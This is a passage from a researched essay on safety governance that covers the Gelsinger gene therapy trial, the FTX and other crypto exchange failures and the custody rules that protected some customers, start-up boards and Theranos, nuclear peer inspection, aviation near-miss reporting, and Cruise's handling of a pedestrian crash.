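Gelsinger had a mild form of OTC deficiency, an inherited disease in which the liver can't properly remove ammonia. Diet and drugs mostly controlled it. The researchers used a disabled cold virus to carry a working gene into the liver, and wanted to find a safe dose. Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* reports that the researchers considered testing it on dying newborns but chose adults with mild disease, who could consent for themselves. NIH's committee approved the plan in 1995 by 12 votes to 1, with four abstentions, after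 some members questioned whether people with a mild disease should take the risk.

The researchers divided 18 volunteers into six groups and gave each group a higher dose than the last. The highest dose was 300 times the lowest. Gelsinger was the second person to receive it, on 13 September. His immune system reacted violently, his organs failed, and he died four days later.

Seventeen people had survived the treatment before Gelsinger, but only one had received his dose. By the method used earlier for product launches, one survivor at that dose rules out only death rates above 95%. Results at lower doses are informative if side effects increase gradually, but the researchers later concluded that the danger rose steeply with the dose. Monkeys were also a poor guide. They had only minor liver problems at Gelsinger's dose, although some died at a dose about 17 times as high.

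The researchers had ignored several of their own safeguards before the death, which the university has maintained nobody could have foreseen. Their plan said the study would halt if a single patient had a serious ("Grade III") reaction. The FDA's *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000) lists five patients whose serious reactions had no explanation other than the treatment and should have stopped the trial. All four patients in the fourth group had serious reactions. The researchers sent the FDA a report about those four but moved to the next dose without discussing it with the agency, although the consent form had promised that they would.

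The researchers also failed to pass on warnings. The FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002) describes a 1998 report to the university's review board that there had been "no significant treatment-related" harm, although one patient had by then had a liver enzyme reading nearly eight times the normal limit. They did not tell volunteers that monkeys had developed a dangerous clotting disorder. Gelsinger shouldn't have been in the trial, because his liver was working too poorly when the infusion began.

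The FDA, however, acknowledged that researchers had told it about some of the serious reactions and that it had allowed them to enrol more patients. Jesse's father also complains about this in *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent*. If the researchers had stopped as required, the FDA might have ended the trial or lowered the dose, but it might also have let them continue.

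James Wilson, who sponsored the trial and directed the university's gene therapy institute, had helped found Genovo, a company that held the rights to his discoveries and gave the institute more than $4 million a year. Wilson and his family owned 30% of Genovo, and the university owned 3.2%. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in 2000, those stakes were worth about $13.5 million and $1.4 million, although the price later fell sharply. Wilson denied that money had influenced any clinical decision, and the evidence doesn't show that it did. Researchers who wanted only to be first could have made the same choices.

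In January 2000 the FDA closed all of the institute's clinical trials. Five years later the university and its partner hospital each agreed to pay the government a little over $500,000, without admitting fault. Each payment was about an eighth of what Genovo had given the institute in one year. Wilson accepted limits on his research with patients until 2010.

Other researchers had failed to report problems too. When NIH and the FDA reminded gene therapy researchers that they had to report serious side effects, NIH received nearly 700 reports, including some of deaths from before Gelsinger's. Many of these patients were already very ill, so the treatment may not have caused the harm. But without the reports, nobody could look for patterns across trials.

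The whole field suffered for what had happened at one institute. The title of Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* reflects the usual view of the damage. But a 1995 NIH review had already found serious weaknesses in the field's basic science. After the death, regulators increased inspections, and in 2004 NIH and the FDA opened a shared database for reporting side effects.

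### Did it matter that the rules came before the money?

In 1974 the people who had to stop their experiments were mostly academics who depended on government grants. They stood to lose time and prestige, but few had investors to answer to. Boyer signed the call for a pause two years before he co-founded Genentech, and signing would have been harder if he had already promised investors a product. By the time companies were ready to manufacture, they could use an existing committee, graded precautions and plasmids NIH had already certified.

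Timing can't explain everything, though. The UCSF breach happened when the industry was tiny, during a race partly for scientific credit. NIH was already relaxing its rules when companies began to register with it in 1980, so compliance was getting easier. Their cooperation doesn't show that they would have obeyed strict rules that threatened a valuable product.

Rules that depend on public funding can fail to control research when private money is available, as happened with in vitro fertilisation. From 1980 the US government effectively stopped funding such research, but private clinics continued it with patients' fees and donations. Cook-Deegan cites a 1988 congressional study which found that, by not funding the research, the government had given up its most direct means of preventing bad practice.

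Gene therapy had rules and regulators before Genovo existed, and the FDA's authority didn't depend on who funded a trial. In 1995 the university's conflict-of-interest committee asked how Wilson could make unbiased decisions about work in which he had a financial stake. A draft of the minutes included a question about the university's liability if a patient died. The committee took away his voting rights in Genovo but let him keep his shares and help run the trial. The university adopted a policy against such holdings in 2003, with exceptions for "compelling circumstances".

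## Why did crypto exchanges lose their customers' money, and what protected some customers?

The main hazard of a crypto exchange is that it may lose or spend the money customers leave with it. This is easier to understand than the hazard early biotechnologists were guarding against, which nobody could measure. Banks and stockbrokers worked out long ago how to look after other people's money, but many of the first exchanges still failed to do it.

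A crypto exchange is a company that lets people trade digital coins, such as bitcoin, for ordinary money or other coins. Each coin has a private key, a long secret number, and anyone who knows the key can send the coin to someone else. No bank can reverse the payment. People can keep their own keys, but to trade on most exchanges they first send their coins to the exchange, which then holds the keys and records what it owes each customer in its own database. Customers see a balance on a screen but can't tell whether the exchange still has the coins.

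Suppose an exchange holds 100 coins for its customers and secretly lends 40 of them to a related company, which loses them. The exchange can keep operating until customers want more than 60 back. Once customers suspect a problem, they all hurry to withdraw, because the exchange will repay the first requests in full and have nothing left for the last.

### The first forty exchanges

In *Beware the Middleman* (2013), Moore and Christin examined 40 bitcoin exchanges that had opened in the previous three years. Eighteen had already closed, and the median exchange had operated for 381 days. After allowing for different opening dates, they estimated that a new exchange had about a 29% chance of closing within a year, with a plausible range of 12% to 42%.

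That is close to the 31% implied by Yang and Aldrich's figures for ordinary new businesses in the United States. Exchanges were therefore not unusually likely to close, but their customers had much more to lose when they did. Moore and Christin's table shows what happened to customers at only eight of the 18 closed exchanges. Four claimed to have repaid them and four had not. (The paper's text gives six and five, but those totals include three exchanges that were still open.)

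Busy exchanges were less likely to close but more likely to suffer a security breach, such as a hack or fraud. Each doubling of trading volume was associated with a 16% lower rate of closure and 67% higher odds of a breach. An exchange that had operated for a year and traded 275 bitcoins a day had about a 20% chance of a breach, compared with 70% for one that traded 5,570. Busy exchanges earn more fees, which keep them in business, but they also hold more coins for thieves to take.

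Exchanges that had suffered a breach closed at more than twice the rate of the others. But that comparison included only nine breached exchanges, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven. By March 2015, 38 of 80 exchanges had closed and at least 26 had suffered a breach.

Mt. Gox, in Tokyo, traded more bitcoins than the other 39 exchanges combined. Thieves had broken in once, in 2011, and the exchange had repaid its customers. Moore and Christin estimated with a model that its risk of closing was about half the average, and only two exchanges had a lower estimate. In February 2014 Mt. Gox went bankrupt after losing about 850,000 bitcoins, though it later found 200,000 of them. Thieves had apparently been taking coins for years without its managers noticing. Customers waited almost ten years for the first repayments.

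### What Ray found at FTX

FTX opened in May 2019. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, claimed that by the end of 2021 it held about $15 billion of assets and handled a tenth of the world's crypto trading. He also controlled Alameda Research, a firm that traded crypto for its owners' profit. In early November 2022, news reports revealed that much of Alameda's apparent wealth was a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and on 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy. John Ray, who had managed what was left of the energy company Enron after its collapse, took over as chief executive that morning.

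Six days later, Ray (2022) told the court in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Bankman-Fried owned about 75% of the company behind FTX.com, the main exchange, and 90% of Alameda. He and his co-founder Gary Wang controlled access to the main businesses' coins. Many companies in the group had never held a board meeting.

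Ray couldn't find an accurate list of the group's bank accounts or a complete list of its employees. Staff asked for payments in an online chat, and supervisors approved them with emojis. Bankman-Fried often used apps that deleted messages after a short time and encouraged employees to do the same. The group also used an unsecured shared email account to access the private keys.

The accounts made the main exchange look healthy because they left out the coins that customers had deposited and the exchange's duty to return them. In September 2022, the exchange's part of the group reported assets of about $2.3 billion and debts of less than $0.5 billion.

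Ray's team published an interim report in April 2023. Blockworks' *8 New Findings About FTX From Exchange's New Management* quotes the report's finding that the group had no internal audit staff to check its own controls. Board oversight was "effectively non-existent". Fifty-six companies in the group produced no financial statements, according to PYMNTS's *New FTX Report Highlights Importance of Treasury Management*. The team had to rebuild many of the records from scratch.

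Somebody also stole coins during the collapse. Ray first estimated the loss at $372 million or more, and the interim report raised the estimate to about $432 million, according to Kitco News' *FTX's first interim report since bankruptcy reveals massive failures* (2023).

Ray wrote his declaration after less than a week in the job, and new managers have a reason to blame the old ones. But prosecutors later proved their case against Bankman-Fried to a jury, so the central accusation is much better supported than it would be by a bankruptcy filing alone.

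### Fraud and missing controls

Bankman-Fried's crime was taking billions of dollars of customers' money, mostly through Alameda, and lying about it. Traders who borrow on an exchange normally have to put up assets as security. If their losses grow too large, the exchange's software automatically sells what they hold. FTX secretly exempted Alameda from parts of this system, so Alameda could keep losing money that belonged to other customers.

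A judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison after his conviction. In June 2026, an appeals court upheld the conviction and an order to forfeit $11 billion. Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction* reports that the judges gave no weight to his claim that he could have repaid everyone. Betting customers' money without their permission is wrong even if the bet pays off. In September 2026, he asked the Supreme Court to review the case.

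The missing controls were a separate failure. Even if Bankman-Fried had been honest, customers could have lost money because a thief could have exploited the badly protected keys. Better controls would also have made the fraud harder to hide. Nobody at FTX compared the coins it held with its records each day, which could have exposed the gap. Ray believed that many employees, including some senior executives, didn't know about the gap, so some of them might have raised the alarm if they had seen it.

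But a dishonest founder who controls a company can ignore its internal controls or dismiss the people who run them. Bankman-Fried disregarded advice to improve oversight. According to the interim report, quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *First Interim Report on FTX Failure*, the small group in charge "stifled dissent". An internal auditor who answered to Bankman-Fried might have lost her job. Stopping him required someone he couldn't dismiss to hold the coins or have the power to inspect them.

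Two outside auditors had approved the 2021 accounts of the companies behind FTX.com and FTX US, FTX's exchange for Americans. Ray thought nobody should rely on those accounts, and he could find no audited accounts for Alameda, where much of the customers' money had gone.

### Why investors didn't insist on controls

Some of the world's most sophisticated investors had valued FTX at tens of billions of dollars (Axios, *FTX's new chief takes aim at former CEO Sam Bankman-Fried*, 2022), but each had only a small stake.

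About 600 outside investors together owned 25% of FTX Trading, the company behind FTX.com, and Ray knew of none who owned more than 2%. Suppose that the company was worth $32 billion, its valuation in early 2022, and that a $2 million inspection had a 5% chance of saving it. The inspection would have been worth $400 million to the outside investors as a group but only about $0.7 million to the average one, and each would have preferred somebody else to pay for it.

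This can't be the whole explanation, because an investor with 1% would have gained $16 million on average and could have afforded the inspection. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, did look into FTX. After the collapse, it said it had spent about eight months on checks and had seen audited accounts showing a profit. It lost $275 million, or 0.09% of its portfolio. An investor with so little of its portfolio at risk has little reason to insist on anything a founder dislikes.

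FTX also misled outsiders. When they asked about its controls, "it lied", according to the interim report quoted by PYMNTS. Investors had little power to demand changes, because Bankman-Fried could outvote all of them together. They could have refused to invest, but in a hot market a founder can find other investors, and some investors want founders to take more risk. FTX's venture capitalists never took board seats. Those seats would have helped only if the directors knew enough to ask where the coins were, and directors chosen for prestige might not have known enough.

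The investors' own accounts can't settle which reason mattered most, since "we were deceived" is a more comfortable explanation than "we didn't check".

### Two companies in the same group

Customers of two other companies in Bankman-Fried's group, FTX Japan and LedgerX, got their assets back in full or never lost access to them. FTX Japan ran an exchange for Japanese customers. LedgerX ran a US market in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, in this case mostly crypto. Both companies had the same ultimate owner as FTX.com and went through the same collapse.

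| | FTX.com | FTX Japan | LedgerX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held customers' coins | Bankman-Fried and Wang controlled access | The Japanese company, in its own offline wallets | Outside custodians |
| Filed for bankruptcy | Yes | Yes, with its parent | No |
| When customers could get their assets | First payments in February 2025 | From 21 February 2023 | Business continued |
| What they got | Cash, based on November 2022 prices | Their own money and coins, in full | Their assets stayed in place |

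Japan's rules came from two earlier thefts. After Mt. Gox failed, a 2016 law that took effect in April 2017 required exchanges to register, hold a minimum amount of capital and keep customers' assets separate from their own. This separation stops an exchange from spending its customers' coins but doesn't protect them from theft. In January 2018 thieves took about $530 million of coins from Coincheck, another Tokyo exchange, which was still waiting for its registration. Coincheck had kept the coins in a wallet connected to the internet.

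A second law, in force from May 2020, tightened the rules. Exchanges must keep at least 95% of customers' coins offline and hold customers' money in a trust, and an auditor must check that customers' assets are separate from the exchange's own (Amaya, 2022, *Regulating the crypto assets landscape in Japan*).

Japanese regulators also acted quickly in 2022. On 10 November, the day before FTX Japan's parent company filed for bankruptcy, they ordered FTX Japan to suspend business and keep its assets in the country. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by SUZUKI Shunichi* (2022), the order was meant to prevent assets from flowing out to related companies. FTX Japan had already stopped withdrawals without explaining why.

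FTX Japan (2023) reported that from 21 February 2023, 101 days after the bankruptcy filing, its customers could withdraw everything they had held. FTX.com's customers waited more than two years for a first payment.

They also got less, because the court valued their coins at prices from November 2022, when the market was low. A customer with one bitcoin had a claim for about $16,900. In February 2025, customers with small claims received about 119% of their claims, or roughly $20,000 for one bitcoin, which by then cost about $95,000. An FTX Japan customer could have withdrawn the bitcoin itself two years earlier. Payments to FTX's other creditors have continued, and FTX (2026) announced a fifth round of about $900 million for July 2026.

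LedgerX had to follow the rules of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States. CFTC chairman Behnam (2022) said in *Testimony of Chairman Rostin Behnam* that these rules required the company to keep customers' property separate, hold enough capital to cover up to a year of operating costs, and pay an independent accountant to audit its coins every year. Markets Media adds that the CFTC examined the company monthly, quarterly and annually.

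When FTX collapsed, its subsidiary LedgerX had $303 million in cash, including customers' money, while all the bankrupt companies together had about $170 million. FTX later sold LedgerX for $50 million, as Knauth reported for Reuters.

### How much credit do the rules deserve?

Regulators had their own reasons to praise these results. Behnam was asking Congress to give the CFTC more power when he called LedgerX an example of "regulation working". FTX had also bought LedgerX and FTX Japan from other owners, so both already had their own staff and systems and might have stayed separate for a while without any rules. FTX Japan was solvent too, and Bloomberg (2023) put its net assets at about $74 million in September 2022. If it had owed more than it had, careful accounts would not have let it repay everyone.

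But Ray, who had no obvious reason to flatter regulators, found the same difference. Bankman-Fried and Wang controlled access to the main businesses' coins, but not to those of LedgerX and certain other regulated companies. At a Senate hearing, published as the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Why Congress Needs to Act* (2024), Behnam explained that the rest of the group couldn't go through LedgerX to take customers' money.

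A licence alone didn't protect customers. FTX US had registered with the Treasury and held state licences for transmitting money, yet it went bankrupt and its customers also had to wait for the court. The rules that worked at LedgerX and FTX Japan were more specific, determining who could move the assets and requiring someone outside the company to check that the assets were there.

The evidence isn't enough to separate the effects of the individual Japanese rules from the effect of the emergency order. The order might have come too late if Bankman-Fried had already been able to move the coins. Without the order, he might have pressured the Japanese managers to send them.

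The separation around LedgerX also had a drawback, because the CFTC had no authority to examine the rest of the group. Its inspectors could visit LedgerX regularly without learning anything about Alameda. Outside the markets it supervised, the CFTC could act only after a fraud had happened. It had brought more than 60 crypto cases since 2014, with penalties of just over $820 million, while FTX alone owed its customers an estimated $11 billion.

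### Proof of reserves

After FTX failed, several large exchanges tried to reassure customers by publishing proof of reserves. An exchange first shows that it controls certain coins, for example by signing a message with their private keys. It then must show how much it owes customers without revealing anyone's balance.

To do this, it turns each customer's balance into a short code that would change if the balance changed. It combines the codes in pairs, adding up the balances, and repeats this with the results until it has a single code and total, which it publishes. With a million customers this takes 20 rounds. A customer needs only about 20 of these codes, not the whole list, to check that the total includes her balance. If an exchange left out 1% of its accounts at random and 500 customers checked theirs, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of them noticed. But a dishonest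 exchange would leave out customers who never log in.

The method is much weaker at revealing other debts. An exchange that has 100 coins, owes its customers 100 and has also borrowed 50 from a lender would pass the test. If it went bankrupt and the law treated customers and the lender alike, each would get back only two-thirds of what they were owed. Rules that make the coins the customers' legal property avoid this, because the lender has no claim on the coins.

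An affiliate's debts can also distort the total an exchange reports owing. If an exchange owes customers 100 coins and a related trading firm owes the exchange 40, a careless or dishonest exchange can enter the firm's account as −40, report that it owes only 60, and so appear to need only 60 coins. Alameda's account at FTX was billions of dollars below zero, so FTX might have passed a badly designed test. An exchange can also borrow coins for the day of the test and return them the next day.

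In March 2023 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors in the United States, warned investors that proof-of-reserves reports are not audits. The reports are still better than nothing, because they make it harder for an exchange to lie about the assets it holds. But they would be a poor replacement for an outside custodian and an inspector who can see the exchange's debts.

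### Binance and Bybit

Binance, the largest exchange, published proof of reserves in November 2022. A year later it pleaded guilty in the United States to failing to run a proper anti-money-laundering programme, transmitting money without a licence and breaking sanctions. It agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty and resigned as chief executive.

The charges didn't accuse Binance of taking customers' money, and it kept paying withdrawals after the plea. Its reserves may have been adequate. But an exchange that lets criminals move money harms people who have never had an account there, and checking its reserves can't detect that harm.

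In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in coins from Bybit, another large exchange. It was the largest crypto theft on record, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The coins were in an offline wallet that required several people to approve each transfer. The thieves broke into the systems of the company that supplied the wallet software and changed what the approvers saw on their screens. The approvers thought they were approving a routine transfer, but they were giving the thieves control of the wallet.

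Keeping coins offline therefore isn't a complete defence, although it prevents simpler thefts like the one at Coincheck. Bybit survived because it could afford the loss. It kept withdrawals open and replaced the missing coins within about three days, partly with loans from other crypto companies. The theft was about 7% of the roughly $20 billion Bybit held for customers. During FTX's collapse, thieves took the equivalent of about 4% of what it owed customers, but by then it had no capital left to cover the loss.

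Coincheck had also repaid its customers from its own money in 2018. In both cases, plentiful capital protected customers, although it didn't prevent the theft. Both also fit Moore and Christin's early finding that large exchanges attract more thieves but are more likely to stay open. As Mt. Gox showed, size helps only if the exchange notices its losses while it can still afford them.

### The rules by 2026

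The European Union now has rules that resemble Japan's. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation requires exchanges to keep customers' coins legally and practically separate from their own, and to compensate customers for coins lost through incidents that are the exchange's responsibility. Compensation only helps customers if the exchange can afford to pay it. Existing companies had until July 2026 at the latest to get authorisation.

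In the United States, the proposed Clarity Act would extend similar protections to ordinary crypto trading. The Crypto Council for Innovation's *How Clarity Act Would Have Protected Americans from FTX* (2026) compares the bill with the failures at FTX. Exchanges would have to register with the CFTC, keep customers' coins with a qualified custodian and accept regular examinations. The bill would also ban them from mixing company and customer money, and require them to limit and disclose conflicts of interest with related trading firms.

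The council represents the crypto industry, which wants the bill to pass, but the requirements match what protected LedgerX's customers. Its claim about FTX is more doubtful, because the law would have applied to FTX US, and most of the missing money belonged to customers of FTX.com. Bankman-Fried ran FTX.com from the Bahamas, and it was not open to Americans.

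## Which governance practices held up under rapid growth?

LedgerX's customers kept their coins because outside custodians held them. Most companies can't hand their main risk to outsiders, so they rely on budgets and approvals, directors, inspectors, and employees who report mistakes. Studies of start-ups show how some of these practices affect growth and profit. The evidence about accidents comes mostly from nuclear power and aviation, which were no longer young industries when they set up the systems described here.

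### Management controls

A management control is a routine that shows managers what is happening or limits what employees can do without approval. Examples are a cash budget, a monthly comparison of spending with that budget, and a rule that two people must sign for any large payment.

*Management Control Systems in Early-Stage Startup Companies* (Davila and Foster, 2007) studied 78 young companies. Those with more employees, venture capital or operations abroad adopted controls faster. Financial planning controls, such as cash budgets, operating budgets and sales forecasts, usually came first. A start-up may therefore keep close track of its money long before it has any routine for tracking hazards.

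Companies urgently need controls at about 50 to 100 employees, when the chief executive can no longer oversee everything in person. *Building Sustainable High-Growth Startup Companies* calls this the "entrepreneurial crisis". One manager, quoted by Castillo (2011), said, "We figure our personalities can go through one floor and two walls." Castillo reports that companies which adopted structured systems early grew three times as fast as their competitors and changed chief executives less often.

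Growth may also push companies to adopt controls. Foster told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that the researchers couldn't prove which caused which, though he thought both happened. The 2007 study estimated the two effects together and found both, but such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions.

Controls do little to restrain a boss who can bypass them, as Bankman-Fried could at FTX. These studies also didn't count injuries or losses to outsiders. Having a routine for approving large payments probably makes it easier for a company to add one for risky launches, but nobody has tested this.

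### Replacing the founder

A founder who is good at inventing a product may be bad at running a company of 500 people, and a board can replace her with somebody more experienced. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) covers 11,929 start-ups founded between 1995 and 2008, of which about 15% replaced at least one founder. Those companies were less likely to go public or find a buyer. This doesn't show that replacing a founder was a mistake, since investors often do it because the company is already in trouble.

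To get around this problem, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to join a rival. When a state makes these agreements harder to enforce, experienced executives can change jobs more easily, so start-ups there replace more founders, whether or not the companies are struggling. Ewens and Marx found that replacing a founder made a company more likely to go public or sell for a good price. Replacement seemed to help more when the founder then left the company, although almost 40% of replaced founders stayed.

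The method assumes that these laws affect a start-up's success only by influencing whether its founders are replaced. They might also affect it in other ways, since weak non-compete agreements make it easier both to hire engineers and to lose them.

Other evidence is mixed. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen, 2021) found that, among 4,172 Danish start-ups, those that replaced their founding chief executive were much more likely to fail, but the survivors grew considerably faster. Start-ups also suffer lasting damage when a founder dies early. The finding about founder deaths doesn't contradict Ewens and Marx, because a board that replaces a founder can choose the timing and have a successor ready.

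Broughman and Wansley report that some prominent venture firms now have a policy of never removing founders. If Ewens and Marx are right, these investors have given up a power that makes companies more valuable. The effect on safety is unknown. A chief executive whom investors hired to speed up growth might expose the public to more risk than the founder did.

### Independent directors and Theranos

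A board can dismiss the chief executive, approve large spending and sell the company, so it matters who controls it. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) traced the boards of 7,780 start-ups between 2002 and 2017. At the first round of funding, founders and other executives controlled 47% of boards. By the fourth, venture capitalists controlled 62%. Between those rounds, a typical board had two executives, two venture capitalists and one independent director, who belonged to neither side and could break a tie.

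Ewens and Malenko think these directors mainly act as mediators at this stage. Founders and investors may both commit more to a company if neither can force through decisions that hurt the other. The data fit this explanation. Companies were 19% more likely to have an independent director with a tie-breaking vote when an early investor had a record of replacing chief executives, and less likely when the investor had backed the founder or chief executive before.

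Plentiful capital shifts power towards founders. Venture capitalists were less likely to control boards in regions where funds had more money left to invest. Their control also fell after 2006 in industries that cloud computing had made cheaper to enter.

An independent director with a tie-breaking vote can help settle disputes between founders and investors. But that vote can't stop a launch that both sides want, even if the product endangers people outside the company.

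Independent directors also need to understand the product. Theranos, which Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. By 2014 its directors included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, a former defence secretary and two former senators. One of the senators had been a heart surgeon, but the board had no expert in laboratory testing. The company offered more than 200 tests, but its own machine could handle only about a dozen. Theranos ran most of the rest on other manufacturers' equipment.

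Tyler Shultz, who worked at Theranos, warned his grandfather George, a director, that the company's tests were unreliable, but George believed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes. Even a sceptical board could have done little against her wishes, because her shares carried nearly all the votes. An earlier board had more power. According to John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the company, the directors decided in 2008 to remove Holmes as chief executive, but she talked them out of it in one meeting.

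After a complaint from another former employee, Erika Cheung, government inspectors examined the company's California laboratory in late 2015 and concluded, as the board had not, that its problems put patients in immediate danger. The inspectors could see the laboratory's records, and their agency could bar it from testing. Theranos later cancelled two years of results from its machines. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, so the case is better evidence about deception than about honest misjudgement. One board is also too little evidence to judge how much relevant expertise helps in general.

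### Inspection by peers

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended stricter regulation and also told the industry to police its own standards. That December, the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Cooperating was in their own interest because an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them.

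After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At that time, a team of about 20 inspectors spent two weeks at each nuclear plant every two years, examining it and watching its operators deal with simulated emergencies. A third of the inspectors worked permanently for INPO, and the rest were on loan from the industry.

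INPO gave each plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of plants received a 1, and 10 to 15% received a 3 or 4. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president read out every plant's grade to the industry's 26 chief executives in a closed room. Any chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

The industry's own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, can see the grades and charges well-rated plants less. A company that left INPO would probably lose its cover.

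INPO also relies on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that can order a plant to close. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where they found employees asleep on the job. More inspections, meetings and letters didn't fix the problems, and in 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the plant needed the NRC's permission to restart.

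The industry's performance improved substantially after 1979. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it could have at full power, and its safety systems automatically shut the reactor down six times a year. By 2007, the median plant produced over 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

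INPO can't take all the credit for the improvement. Every American company that runs a nuclear plant has belonged to it from the start, so there is no comparison group. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, also credits the companies themselves and a strong regulator for improvements since about 2000. The figures also measure fairly common problems rather than meltdowns. Roughly 100 reactors ran for 28 years without another meltdown, but that rules out only rates above about one in 900 per reactor per year, at which 100 reactors would still average a meltdown every nine years.

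The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident. In March 2002 workers found a football-sized hole in the lid of its reactor vessel, where leaking acid had eaten away the steel. Until then the NRC had rated every aspect of the plant "green", its best rating, according to a U.S. House hearing. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that the NRC's inspectors had seen signs of leaks and corrosion but hadn't realised how important they were. NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* adds that the plant, the industry and the NRC had all paid too little attention to experience at other plants, though sharing such experience was one of INPO's main jobs.

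INPO now adjusts its inspections to a plant's record. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, explains that INPO monitors plants' data continuously and that its basic visiting team has only four people. INPO sends more people to weaker plants. Teams of 18 to 25 still carry out separate international reviews. Sending smaller teams to plants with good records saves effort, but it could miss another plant like Davis-Besse, whose official ratings were excellent.

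The Deepwater Horizon commission warned against self-policing without a regulator. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. In 2008, after several of these banks had badly misjudged the housing market, the SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed".

Nuclear power also had advantages that a young industry may lack. It had a small number of fixed plants with similar, well-known designs, and it hardly expanded for three decades after Three Mile Island. Companies whose products change every few months have more secrets to protect, and their inspectors' knowledge goes out of date sooner. INPO's record is therefore good evidence about how to manage a serious hazard, but not about how to do so during rapid growth.

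### Reporting near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme in 1975 to collect reports of such near misses. After six months it had received none, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots had a reason not to report their own mistakes to it. The airline pilots' union argued that somebody else should receive the reports, and in 1976 NASA took over collecting them.

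NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA's *Advisory Circular AC* (2011) bars the agency from using the reports to punish people. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation another way, it still waives the penalty if the pilot reported the violation to NASA within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

Suppose a pilot strays off course, the FAA has a 5% chance of finding out, and the penalty is a 60-day suspension. She loses 3 days on average if she keeps quiet and all 60 if she confesses to the FAA. Reporting to NASA carries no penalty and protects her if the FAA finds out later, so the rules give her a reason to report as well as removing her fear of doing so.

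Pilots, controllers and mechanics have since sent NASA more than a million reports, whereas the FAA had received very few. This suggests that protecting people who report matters. NASA's independence and the promise of immunity were introduced together, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. It is harder to say how many accidents the reports have prevented. The number of reports doesn't measure how often mistakes happen, because it also depends on how willing people are to report them.

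But collecting information is not enough. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds* reports that investigators found 15,214 earlier events in which aircraft came too close, 85 of them serious. Officials had reviewed such events case by case.

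This pattern looks more obvious in hindsight than it was, but some people had noticed the danger beforehand. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* reports that other helicopter operators and local air traffic controllers had raised concerns, and that the FAA didn't act on their recommendations. Investigators blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path. Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) lists other causes, including controllers' habit of relying on pilots to see and avoid each other.

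### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise and Waymo both ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, and in August 2023 they received permission to charge for rides there at any hour. Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors, was also expanding into several other cities. A week after the decision, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told Cruise to halve its fleet in the city while it investigated.

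On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped, but its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what happened next. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met the DMV the following day. In meetings with officials, Cruise's staff tried to play a video of the crash and planned to show it without explanation. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also told reporters about the first part of the crash and left out the rest.

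Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but didn't find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Cruise paid for the investigation, so the findings more favourable to it deserve some caution. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000.

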